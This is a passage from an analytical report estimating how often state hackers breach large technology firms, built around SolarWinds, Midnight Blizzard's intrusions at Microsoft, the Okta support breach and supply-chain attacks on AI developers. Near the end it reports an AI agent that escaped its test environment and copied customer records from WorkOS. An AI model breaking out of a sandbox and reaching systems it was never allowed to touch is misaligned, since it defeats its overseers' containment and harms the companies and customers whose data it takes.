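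## Russian intelligence inside Microsoft: SolarWinds and Midnight Blizzard

Russian as well as Chinese state hackers broke into Microsoft in these years. One Russian group viewed the company's source code in late 2020, infected a support agent's computer in 2021, read senior leaders' email from November 2023 and accessed source code again in early 2024. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard (formerly Nobelium), while other researchers call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and British governments identify it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

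### A tampered update from SolarWinds

Thousands of companies and government agencies managed their computer networks with Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds. According to CyberScoop's *SEC hits four companies with fines for misleading disclosures around SolarWinds hack*, the SVR got into SolarWinds's network and corrupted a genuine Orion update, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers. The update contained a back door. An attack through a supplier gets around many of a firm's defences, because the firm's own staff install the corrupted software.

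The hackers exploited few of these openings, with fewer than one known victim for every hundred installations. DatacenterDynamics reported that about 17,000 organisations installed the update, and CyberScoop puts the campaign's known victims at nearly 100 private organisations and at least nine federal agencies.

Microsoft was among the firms the hackers pursued further. In December 2020 it said it had found and removed the tampered software. On 31 December, Microsoft (2020) added that someone had used an employee account to view source code in several repositories, though the account had no permission to change anything. The company said this did not raise its risk, because it lets its engineers read one another's code and plans its defences assuming that attackers know the code.

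In its final account, Microsoft (2021) said the intruders had also downloaded code for small parts of three products: Azure, its cloud platform; Intune, which manages employees' devices; and Exchange, its email system. The Azure code included parts that handle security and logins. In nearly all the other repositories they reached, the intruders opened only a few files, which they had found by searching. They first viewed code in late November 2020 and kept trying to get back in until early January 2021.

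The intruders' search terms suggested that they were looking for secrets, such as passwords that engineers had left in the code. Microsoft forbids this practice, and it found no working credentials when it checked current and older versions of the repositories. It also said that the intruders had not obtained privileged accounts or forged login tokens for its corporate systems. Its defences did limit the damage, but the claim that viewing code adds no risk is harder to accept, because intruders can search the code for mistakes, as they could with Google's login code.

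### How far the group got at other technology firms

FireEye, a security company, was the first firm to report a break-in. On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen its *red-team tools*, programs that imitate real attacks to test customers' defences. It published hundreds of countermeasures in case the thieves used or released the tools. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said in a statement quoted by DW that the attackers had used a combination of techniques his company had never seen. DW also reported that they had mainly looked for information about government customers. According to TechTarget, FireEye traced the breach to SolarWinds about a week later.

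Cisco, Intel, Nvidia, VMware and Belkin installed the update. According to DatacenterDynamics, each said it had found no sign that anyone had used the back door or harmed its systems. These were early statements, and Microsoft's own early statement had not mentioned source code.

More detail about four other firms came out in October 2024, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined them for playing down their breaches. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing.

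- **Unisys**, an IT services company, found that the intruders had used seven network accounts and 34 cloud accounts over 16 months, some of them with administrators' powers. They transferred more than 33 gigabytes of data.
- **Avaya**, which makes business phone and messaging systems, lost at least 145 shared files. The intruders also watched the email of the staff who were responding to the breach. Another company had to tell Avaya about the intrusion into its email and files, which probably did not begin with Orion.
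- **Check Point**, a security company, found two infected servers and signs that the intruders had moved through its corporate network and installed malicious software. It says it found no evidence that they reached customer data, code or other sensitive information.
- **Mimecast**, which provides email security, suffered the most damaging of the four breaches. The intruders stole a certificate that about 10 percent of its customers used to authenticate their connections, as Ropes &amp; Gray's *SEC Announces Settlements with Four Issuers regarding Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024) reports. They used it to get into five customers' cloud platforms. They also read internal email and copied source code, according to Davis Polk's *SEC charges public companies with inadequate disclosures*.

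### The support agent's computer

By June 2021 the group had broken into Microsoft again. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Microsoft said it had found information-stealing software on the computer of a customer support agent, who could see basic account details for a small number of customers. The group had used some of this information in further attacks.

TechTarget's *SolarWinds hackers compromised Microsoft support agent* says that the hackers used the agent's computer to break into three customers' networks. Microsoft's statement, as quoted by The Stack, is less specific. Microsoft said it knew of three compromised organisations in a wider password-guessing campaign, but did not say that the support agent's data had led to all three breaches.

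### A guessed password and an old test application

In late November 2023 the group used a *password spray* against Microsoft, trying a few common passwords on many accounts, since trying thousands on one account would quickly lock it. Microsoft later explained that the group had limited the number of accounts and attempts, and had sent its traffic through home internet connections so that it looked like it came from ordinary users.

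One of the guesses worked. The account was in an old *tenant* (an area of Microsoft's cloud reserved for one organisation) that Microsoft had set up for testing. The account did not have multifactor authentication, so the password was enough to log in.

The test account gave the group access to an old test application that had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate system. An application here is a program that an organisation allows to act on its data, such as a scheduling tool that reads employees' calendars. It can use its own credentials rather than an employee's, so an employee's hardware key does not protect against its misuse. The group took over the test application, created more applications of its own and used the test application to give them access to mailboxes.

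The group then read and copied email and attachments from what Microsoft called "a very small percentage" of its corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. According to Microsoft (2024), the group was at first looking for information about itself. This resembles the surveillance of Avaya's responders three years earlier. Intruders who know what defenders have noticed can change their methods before they are caught.

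Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, by checking logs of mailbox activity against what it knew of the group's methods. According to its SEC filing, *Form 8-K* (2024), the company removed the group's access to the accounts on about 13 January. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 19 January.

### From email to source code

In its January announcement, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the group had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to gain further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The company said it still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers, but this time it did not mention AI systems.

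Some of the stolen messages contained passwords or other secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other, and the group tried to use them. It also increased some parts of its attack, including password sprays, as much as tenfold from January to February. In an amended filing, Microsoft (2024) described the attack as continuing and warned that "further unauthorized access may occur". Closing the mailboxes in January had not ended the breach, because the group could keep using what it had read.

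The victims included the US government. In the emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024), CISA told federal agencies that the group had taken their correspondence with Microsoft and that this posed a "grave and unacceptable risk". It ordered agencies to replace any exposed passwords and keys and to work out what else the messages had revealed. Microsoft was still alerting more customers to stolen email around the end of June, according to a headline in NCSC Ireland's *Latest News Articles*.

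This is the most important part of the case for an AI developer. Employees put passwords, keys and descriptions of internal systems in their email, so intruders who steal it can use it to break into other systems weeks after the company believes it has removed them.

### Seven months inside Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Five days after Microsoft's announcement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and other business computing equipment, disclosed a breach by what it believed was the same group. According to the company's filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), the group had been copying data since May 2023 from a small percentage of mailboxes, including some belonging to security staff. HPE learned of this on 12 December, about seven months after it began.

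Someone had already notified HPE in June 2023 that the group had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint. HPE hired outside experts and took measures "intended to eradicate the activity", but now thinks the two incidents are probably related. Either the group stayed in the mailboxes throughout the clean-up or it got back in afterwards. The Record's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise tells SEC it was breached by Russia’s 'Cozy Bear'* notes that HPE did not disclose the June incident at the time and did not answer when asked who had alerted it in December.

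HPE's email system was Microsoft's Office 365, according to CRN's *HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack*. The group didn't necessarily reach HPE through Microsoft, and Crouse (2024), in *Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders' Emails*, cautioned that the two attacks might be unrelated. The dates support this, because the group gained access to HPE's mail six months before the break-in at Microsoft. Microsoft warned other targets after investigating its own breach, but HPE had already been warned in December, a month before Microsoft discovered that breach.

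### Simple methods can be enough

The same group that impressed Mandia with new techniques in 2020 got into Microsoft three years later by guessing a password. A state group has no reason to use its best methods when simpler ones work. Microsoft sells security products and employs many of the people who track this group, but it had not applied its current security rules to an old test tenant. Microsoft said those rules would have required multifactor authentication on a newly created tenant.

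A developer's best defences are therefore a poor guide to its risk if weaker systems are connected to the same network. Money helps less than one might expect, since a rich company usually has more systems to protect. The Microsoft case implies less about a young company, which has had less time to accumulate forgotten accounts.

The first step was simple, but the operation as a whole took more than an amateur's skill. The group had to avoid detection and recognise what the test application could do, and Microsoft described the later stages as a "sustained, significant commitment" of resources.

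### The same group comes back

Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft at least three times in just over three years. In January 2021 and February 2024, it kept trying after Microsoft had removed it. It also pursued other technology firms. TeamViewer, which makes remote-access software, blamed the group for a breach in June 2024, according to The Record's *TeamViewer*. TeamViewer (2024) said the intruders had used an employee's account to copy the staff directory, including encrypted passwords, but had not reached its products or customer data.

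Repeated breaches of one company make a base rate harder to interpret. Suppose ten firms suffer four breaches in four years, an average rate of 10 percent per firm per year. If each firm faces that risk independently every year, about 34 percent of firms should suffer at least one breach over the period. But if one firm suffers all four, only 10 percent of firms are breached. The average would then greatly overstate the risk to a typical firm and understate the risk to the firm that hackers keep choosing.

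Whether an AI developer becomes a lasting target, as Microsoft is, depends on how much a state wants what it has. Microsoft is a lasting target because governments keep their email with it and many other organisations run its software. If a state came to value a developer's models as highly, it would probably try again after an operation failed or was discovered. A developer that has already lost email or code to a state hacking group should assume a higher than average risk of another breach, since the group has learned something about its staff and systems.

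### What the Secure Future Initiative has changed

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security programme, in late 2023, around the time the Russian group guessed the password. In January 2024 it said the breach showed an urgent need to move faster, and that it would apply its current standards to old systems even if this disrupted its business.

According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. Several results address weaknesses that the group exploited. Microsoft says that phishing-resistant multifactor authentication now protects 99.97 percent of its user-device pairs. It has removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. It also reports 98.7 percent "cross-boundary credential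 isolation", which presumably means that credentials from one area, such as a test tenant, seldom work in another.

These are large changes, and the number of unused applications gives some idea of how many openings Microsoft had left. But the percentages can cover only the systems Microsoft knows about, and the danger in 2023 came from a neglected one. The group needed only one account, and even with complete records, 99.97 percent coverage at a company with a million pairings of users and devices would leave 300 without this protection.

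Microsoft has also built an AI system that looks for combinations of small weaknesses in a cloud service's code, login settings and network. That is the right kind of search, because the 2023 attackers needed both the weak account and the powerful application to reach the leaders' email. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the system's findings, which indicates that it raises few false alarms but doesn't show how many weaknesses it misses.

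Nearly all the evidence about the programme comes from Microsoft. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a journalist's response to an earlier edition, rejected the claim that this was the largest security engineering effort in history. Thurrott pointed out that Microsoft had halted development of its main software for a security drive 22 years earlier and had not done so this time. He still thought the company was sincere about improving. His article judges Microsoft's priorities but does not test its defences. Results from outside teams trying to break in would be much better evidence.

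### Depth of access

| Firm and period | Deepest level | Basis for the placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, 2020–21 | Source code | Downloaded parts of Azure, Intune and Exchange |
| FireEye, 2020 | Source code | Stole the red-team tools |
| Mimecast, found January 2021 | Critical secret | Stole and used a customer certificate |
| Unisys, from 2020 | Internal communications | Copied confidential data |
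| Avaya, 2020 | Internal communications | Read email and shared files |
| Check Point, 2020 | Foothold | Moved through the network; no known loss |
| Cisco, Intel, Nvidia, VMware, Belkin, 2020 | Foothold at most | Installed the back door; no known use |
| Microsoft, 2021 | Internal communications | Took customers' account details |
| HPE, 2023 | Internal communications | Read email and SharePoint files |
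| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Source code | Used stolen email to reach repositories |
| TeamViewer, 2024 | Internal communications | Copied the staff directory |

The 2023–24 intrusion at Microsoft counts as one breach in this table because the group used information from stolen email to reach the code. It ranks below the deepest level because, although the group obtained some customers' passwords and keys, there is no public evidence that it obtained anything comparable to the signing key that Storm-0558 used.

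FireEye's placement is debatable. If its red-team tools were its most closely guarded assets, the breach reached a critical secret, but a security company would probably be hurt more if attackers stole what it knows about its customers' weaknesses. Mimecast is a clearer case because its certificate gave access to other organisations' systems, though only those of some customers.

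## The Okta support-system breach and the firms reached through it

Okta sells login services to more than 18,000 organisations. In autumn 2023 an intruder spent nearly three weeks in Okta's customer-support system, stole customers' login tokens and used them to enter the Okta accounts of five customers. As with SolarWinds, the intruder could reach many firms through one supplier. One of the five, Cloudflare, later blamed a state for a second intrusion into its systems, which used credentials stolen in the Okta breach. But nobody has said publicly who broke into Okta, so it is doubtful whether the case belongs in a count of state breaches.

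### Why a login provider is worth attacking

An employee whose company uses Okta signs in once, and Okta then confirms her identity to the company's email, file storage, code repositories and other services. The company's Okta administrators decide who has an account and what each account can open. Someone who takes over an administrator's session can create an account and give it access to most of the company's systems.

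An intruder who controlled Okta's main login service could in principle do this at every customer, but that did not happen in 2023. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, wrote in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023) that the support system was separate from the login service, which the breach had not affected.

The support system was valuable because of the files customers uploaded to it. When a customer reports a fault, Okta's staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of browser traffic that helps them reproduce the problem. The recording can contain login tokens that are still valid, and many users of the support system are administrators.

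### A password in a personal Google account

*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), Okta's root-cause report, traces the breach to a *service account*, an account that programs normally use for automated work. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

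Multifactor authentication does not suit service accounts, because a program cannot produce a code from a phone. Okta could have protected the account in other ways, such as restricting logins to certain internet addresses and regularly replacing the account's credentials, as Dan Goodin of Ars Technica suggested (quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, 2023).

The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October 2023. Customers noticed almost at once:

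- **29 September.** 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity. Okta suspected that malware or phishing had hit 1Password itself.
- **2 October.** BeyondTrust, a security company, reported that someone had tried to create a powerful administrator account in its Okta system. One of its engineers had sent Okta a HAR file 30 minutes earlier. BeyondTrust's technology chief told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company said the next day that it was fairly confident Okta had suffered a breach.
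- **13 October.** BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that the intruder had used.
- **16 and 17 October.** Okta searched its records for that address, found the service account and shut it down.

Okta investigated for 14 days without finding the intruder's downloads in its own logs. The support system records one type of event when someone opens a file from within a support case and a different type when someone uses the tab that lists all files. The intruder had used the tab, but Okta had searched only for the first type of event.

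By Okta's count, the intruder took files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five. SC Media's *Okta breach linked to employee's personal Google account* names three of the five as Cloudflare, 1Password and BeyondTrust and says the other two had not come forward.

Cloudflare found the intruder in its Okta account on 18 October, a day after Okta had closed the service account. The intruder probably used a stolen token that Okta had not yet cancelled. According to Okta's timeline, on the 17th it cancelled the tokens in the files it knew about, but its logs were missing the intruder's final hours. It did not find further stolen files and cancel their tokens until the 19th.

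On 29 November Okta revised its account to say that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system, except some government customers on separate systems. Nothing else was exposed for nearly 97 percent of these users, and Okta told The Hacker News (*Okta Data Breach*, 2023) that it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. A list of administrators is still useful for phishing, particularly because 6 percent of Okta's customers did not require multifactor authentication for their administrators.

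### What Cloudflare found in November

Cloudflare, which runs a global network that speeds up and protects websites, contained the intruder quickly in October. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company had spotted the activity more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. Cloudflare then set about replacing the thousands of credentials that the breach had exposed, but it missed one access token and the credentials of three service accounts because staff believed they were unused.

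*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what followed. On 14 November someone began testing the four leftover credentials. The intruder used them to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database and read 202 pages and 36 tickets, including at least one about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 22 November the intruder installed software that gave lasting access to the server, and over the next day viewed 120 source-code repositories and packed 76 of them into archives. Cloudflare could not confirm that the archives had left the server but decided to treat them as stolen.

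On 23 November the intruder added one of the service accounts to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Cloudflare had removed him by the next day. Its access controls and hardware keys had blocked his attempts to go further, including one on a new data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare still replaced more than 5,000 credentials and returned the São Paulo equipment to the manufacturers for inspection.

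### Was it a state?

There is hardly any *attribution* for the Okta breach, meaning a judgement of who carried it out, whether from the victim, a government or outside researchers. Okta's root-cause report names no state or group. Its deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity that the intruder was a "known threat actor" that had targeted Okta and its customers before. That description fits criminals at least as well as spies. Lapsus$ had reached Okta through a support contractor in early 2022, and Scattered Spider, another criminal group, had targeted Okta in August 2023. Most of the internet addresses that Okta published belonged to commercial VPN services, which anyone can use to hide their location.

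The claim that a state was involved rests on Cloudflare's account of the November intrusion. Prince and colleagues wrote that, after working with contacts in industry and government, they believed a "nation state attacker" was responsible. Near the end of the post, they described the attacker as "likely a nation-state". They named no country and published no evidence for the attribution. CrowdStrike, the security company Cloudflare hired, confirmed the extent of the intrusion, but the post does not say that CrowdStrike endorsed the attribution.

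The intruder's behaviour somewhat supports Cloudflare's view that a state was responsible. The intruder searched for information on remote access, passwords and the network's design, and ignored customer data. A spy seeking lasting access to a network that carries other organisations' traffic would do the same. But Lapsus$ had also stolen source code, and the software the intruder installed is freely available and widely used. Companies also have a motive to blame states, since a breach by a government is less embarrassing than one by a teenager. That motive is less of a worry here because Cloudflare was frank about its own mistake, and the company probably had information from government contacts that it could not publish.

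Even if Cloudflare is right that a state was behind the November intrusion, the group that broke into Okta may not have worked for one. Prince and colleagues treat the Okta breach and the November intrusion as one attack. This is the simplest reading, because thieves usually use the credentials they steal. But they also sell them, and nearly four weeks passed between the October intrusion at Cloudflare and the first use of the remaining stolen credentials. As of December 2026, no government or research firm appears to have publicly named the group behind either the Okta breach or the November intrusion.

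### Two ways to count it

This doubt affects the count of state breaches. Counting only breaches attributed to a named state makes the total too low, because good spies are hard to identify, while also counting every unexplained breach makes it too high, because criminals carry out many intrusions. The table gives the number of state breaches that each rule would add.

| Rule | Okta | Cloudflare |
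| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only if a government or outside researchers blame a state | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the victim's own judgement | 0 | 1 |
| Also accept that one group did both | 1 | 1 |
| Weight each breach by its probability | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For illustration, the last row uses an 80 percent chance that a state was behind the Cloudflare intrusion and, if so, a 75 percent chance that the same state broke into Okta. Multiplying the two gives a 60 percent chance that a state breached Okta. For simplicity, this leaves out the chance that a state breached Okta but criminals breached Cloudflare.

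The second rule is the most reasonable for a main count. Cloudflare and Okta each investigated their own intrusion, but Cloudflare reached a view and Okta published none. Okta should therefore be left out of the main count and added only to a wider one that tests how much the result depends on doubtful cases. If the main count had ten breaches, adding Okta would raise the rate by a tenth. Under the third rule, the Okta and Cloudflare entries would also not be independent, since a single operation would have produced both.

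### Vendors of AI developers

Whoever was responsible, the Okta breach shows that attackers can reach a firm through its vendors. Cloudflare had hardware keys and a zero-trust network, but an intruder still read its source code because of a password stored in an Okta employee's Google account. Frontier AI developers depend on outside firms for logins, training data and customer analytics, and their programmers use open-source software maintained by outsiders. Since late 2025, attackers have used all of these routes to reach AI developers or information about them.

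The incident with the clearest link to a state involved Axios, a free library that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published two versions containing a back door, which stayed available for about three hours. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran one of them. The job had access to the certificate that Macs use to check that an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

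Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Unlike Cloudflare, these Google researchers published their reasons. The back door was an updated version of one the group had used before, and the attack shared infrastructure with the group's earlier operations. North Korea is widely thought to fund its government through hacking, so a broad count could include this as a state-linked foothold at a frontier AI developer. But the attack is little evidence of anyone's determination to break into OpenAI, because the attackers tampered with a library that people download more than 100 million times a week and may not have known that OpenAI used it.

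OpenAI responded by speeding up new protections, including a setting that blocks software packages until they have been public for some time. Two employees' computers did not yet have that setting when a similar attack came in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malicious code in another free library used those computers to reach some internal source-code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's applications, which the company replaced. OpenAI said the attack affected no other code or information. It identified the campaign as Mini Shai-Hulud but did not name the people behind it.

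Criminals carried out the most revealing breach of a supplier. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor was breached through LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting programs to AI models, in which a group called TeamPCP had planted code to steal credentials. Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Unconfirmed reports said the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. The breach therefore put the developers' algorithmic insights at risk on a network none of them controlled.

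In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Members of a private Discord group began using it the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location partly from information leaked from Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no effect on its core systems. The group could use the model but is not known to have copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China already had. His suspicion is reasonable, but he offered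 no evidence for it.

A breach at Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, exposed less. It began with a fraudulent text message in November 2025. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reported that the attacker got the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI said that no passwords, keys or conversations were exposed. No one has confirmed who was responsible.

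The closest parallel to Okta is WorkOS, another login provider, which serves OpenAI and Anthropic (Antipov, 2026, *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*). In October 2026, ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, was used to copy customer records from one of WorkOS's internal sales tools. There is no public evidence that the records included either developer's data. CrowdStrike had already reported a China-linked group using ARTEX, so an observer in early November could easily have suspected China. On 6 November, WorkOS said that a security researcher had come forward, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The researcher had been testing an AI agent, which escaped its test environment and broke into WorkOS without anyone intending it. If the researcher had not come forward, the breach might have remained a suspected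 Chinese operation.

### Depth of access

The Okta breach belongs at the level of internal communications, which includes support tickets. The stolen tokens are a reason to place it higher, alongside the theft of Mimecast's certificate, but many customers relied on that one certificate. Each token from Okta's files worked for only one user, and only until it expired or Okta cancelled it. The intruder is not known to have reached Okta's own critical secrets, which are the keys of its main login service.

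Cloudflare's breach belongs at the source-code level. The October and November intrusions count as one breach because the second used credentials from the first. BeyondTrust and 1Password belong at the foothold level. Both said they had lost no customer data, and BeyondTrust caught the intruder while they were still trying to create an administrator account.

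## Choosing which firms and breaches to count

The breaches described so far are famous because the intruders got far into large companies and somebody noticed. They show what states can do, but they aren't enough to calculate a breach rate, just as a list of plane crashes isn't enough to calculate the risk of flying without the number of flights. For breaches, the denominator is the number of companies multiplied by the number of years, including the quiet years at companies that never made the news.

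Choosing firms such as Google and Microsoft because they were breached makes this worse, since it guarantees a breach at every firm studied. A fair estimate of the breach rate requires choosing firms on other grounds, such as size, and searching equally hard for breaches at each.

### State breaches beyond the famous ones

In late 2014 a hacker working for officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, stole part of Yahoo's user database, which covered more than 500 million accounts, and the code Yahoo used to create login cookies. *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice in March 2017, gives this account and announces charges against two FSB officers and two criminal hackers. The group used the stolen material to make its own cookies and open the mail in at least 6,500 accounts without a password.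 The method resembles the token forgery at Microsoft nine years later, so the Yahoo breach belongs at the level of a critical secret. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one includes names, dates and a list of what the hackers took, which is more than most attributions offer.

According to the SEC (2018), Yahoo's security team learned within days of the December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had taken what the team called the company's "crown jewels". Yahoo's successor company later paid a $35 million penalty because Yahoo had not told investors about the breach. The indictment alleges that the hackers kept access to the network until September 2016, 21 months after the team found out.

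Juniper, which makes networking equipment, took much longer to understand what had happened. In December 2015, its chief information officer disclosed in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015) that staff had found "unauthorized code" in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker take control of a firewall or read the encrypted traffic passing through it, and Worrall did not say who was responsible. Almost five years later, Juniper Networks (2020) wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had been able to review and change the source code.

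The letter named no country. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which cites two people involved in the investigation and an internal document, identifies the hackers as APT5, a group linked to the Chinese government. In 2012 they stole the firewall's source code from an engineer's computer. They soon returned and altered an encryption algorithm on the server where Juniper prepared new versions of the software. In 2014 they broke in again and added a hidden master password. Juniper noticed both break-ins when they happened, but took them for unrelated thefts of trade secrets and played them down to the FBI.

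The Cloud Hopper campaign targeted managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other organisations. From about 2014, a group called APT10 stole administrators' passwords from these providers and used them to enter the networks of clients in at least 12 countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* ties the group to China's civilian intelligence service but does not name the providers. Reuters named eight, as relayed by Carrier Management (2019): HPE, IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC. The evidence that the campaign reached these particular firms therefore comes from reporters' unnamed sources, although the evidence for the campaign itself is official.

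HPE is the best documented of the eight. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) reports that in September 2016 security staff at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson traced intruders to a connection with HPE. Internal communications is a safer category for HPE than critical secrets because it is unclear how many of its clients the group could reach, though a service provider's access to its clients is arguably its critical secret. For the other seven, the public evidence supports only a foothold.

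The Dutch chip maker NXP had intruders in its network from late 2017 to early 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) blames Chimera, a Chinese group, for monitoring employees' communications and stealing chip designs. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, says that large amounts of sensitive data left the network, but that it was unclear which designs or software they included. Chip designs are a chip maker's nearest equivalent to source code, so the case belongs at the source-code level, though with some doubt.

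Investigators from the security company Fox-IT discovered NXP's breach by luck. They were looking into a similar attack on the airline Transavia when they saw connections coming from NXP's addresses. NXP mentioned the breach in several annual reports but said it expected no material effect on its business. The same hackers also got into seven Taiwanese chip companies, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*.

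F5 sells BIG-IP, a widely used product that directs and protects traffic on large organisations' networks. In an SEC filing in October 2025, F5 disclosed that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had kept long-term access to its systems. The intruders copied part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed, though F5 said it knew of no critical ones among them. F5 had learned of the breach on 9 August and disclosed it two months later, after the Justice Department decided that a delay was warranted.

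The rest comes from people F5 had briefed, who spoke to Bloomberg in an article that Claims Journal (2025) reprinted. They said the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. One source explained that intruders typically do this to outlast a company's logs. The sources blamed China, which denied it. Cassidy (2025), a US senator, repeated the 2023 date in a letter to F5, but the letter cites Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm the date.

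Bloomberg's sources also said that the F5 hackers had used BRICKSTORM, a back door that runs on equipment such as firewalls, which cannot run ordinary security software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that suspected China-linked groups used it against technology companies, online software providers and law firms. In several cases the intruders downloaded whole code repositories, and in some they read the mail of developers and system administrators. These breaches would probably qualify for a count, but Yoder and colleagues, who work for Google, did not name the victims. F5 may be one of them, so adding them could count it twice.

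Few breaches from 2026 can be counted yet. The clearest is the foothold at OpenAI through the Axios library, which Google and CrowdStrike (2026) both attribute to North Korean hackers. CrowdStrike also reported that a Chinese group it calls WARP PANDA repeatedly exploited flaws at North American technology organisations in the year to March 2026 and kept its access, but it did not name the organisations.

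### Apple, Amazon and Meta

No victim, government or security company appears to have publicly blamed a state for reading internal communications, or anything more valuable, on the corporate networks of Apple, Amazon or Meta. In the closest case, Facebook (now Meta) and Apple each said in February 2013 that malware from a website for app developers had infected some employees' computers, but neither company blamed a state.

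States attack these companies' users, for example by putting spyware on a dissident's iPhone, but this gives the attacker control of one person's phone, not Apple's network. Similarly, in the Yahoo case, the FSB officers paid a hacker to get into more than 80 accounts at other mail providers, including Google, but that was not a breach of Google itself.

It is unclear why the three companies have no such breach on record. Lack of interest from states cannot fully explain it, since Amazon's cloud stores data for governments, as Microsoft's does. The companies may have better defences, or they may have had breaches that they missed or kept quiet. Whatever the reason, they belong in the denominator. Leaving them out would make the rate two and a half times as high, because the same breaches would be divided by two firms instead of five.

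### Which firms

The simplest reference class is the five companies usually called Big Tech: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Meta. The list is short enough to search thoroughly for breaches at each firm and count the years exactly. All five have the money and expertise that the argument about AI developers depends on. But five firms is a very small sample, and Microsoft accounts for most of the breaches. The list also relies on hindsight. Few people in 2009 would have put Facebook among the five largest technology companies, and the list leaves out Yahoo, a giant of the early internet.

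Including all large technology firms would add many more breaches, but it would also require defining "large" and listing every firm that qualified in each year. Most of these firms also get less attention from journalists and security researchers than Microsoft does, so a lack of reported breaches is weaker evidence that none occurred. For example, NXP's breach took almost six years to reach the newspapers.

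The third option is to take firms that hold one very valuable secret, as RSA, F5 and Okta do. These firms most resemble an AI developer, because a single theft would justify years of effort by a state. But people tend to recognise such firms only after a breach. Hardly anyone would have thought of Mimecast's certificate as such a secret before the Russians stole it. A fair sample would have to start from a written definition, such as every company above a certain size that sells login services or firewalls, and include all those with no known breach. Without that, this group is biased towards breached firms, as the list of famous cases is.

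The five large companies are the best choice for the main count, mostly because their denominator is certain. The other two groups help in judging whether the five are typical.

### Which years, and how to date a breach

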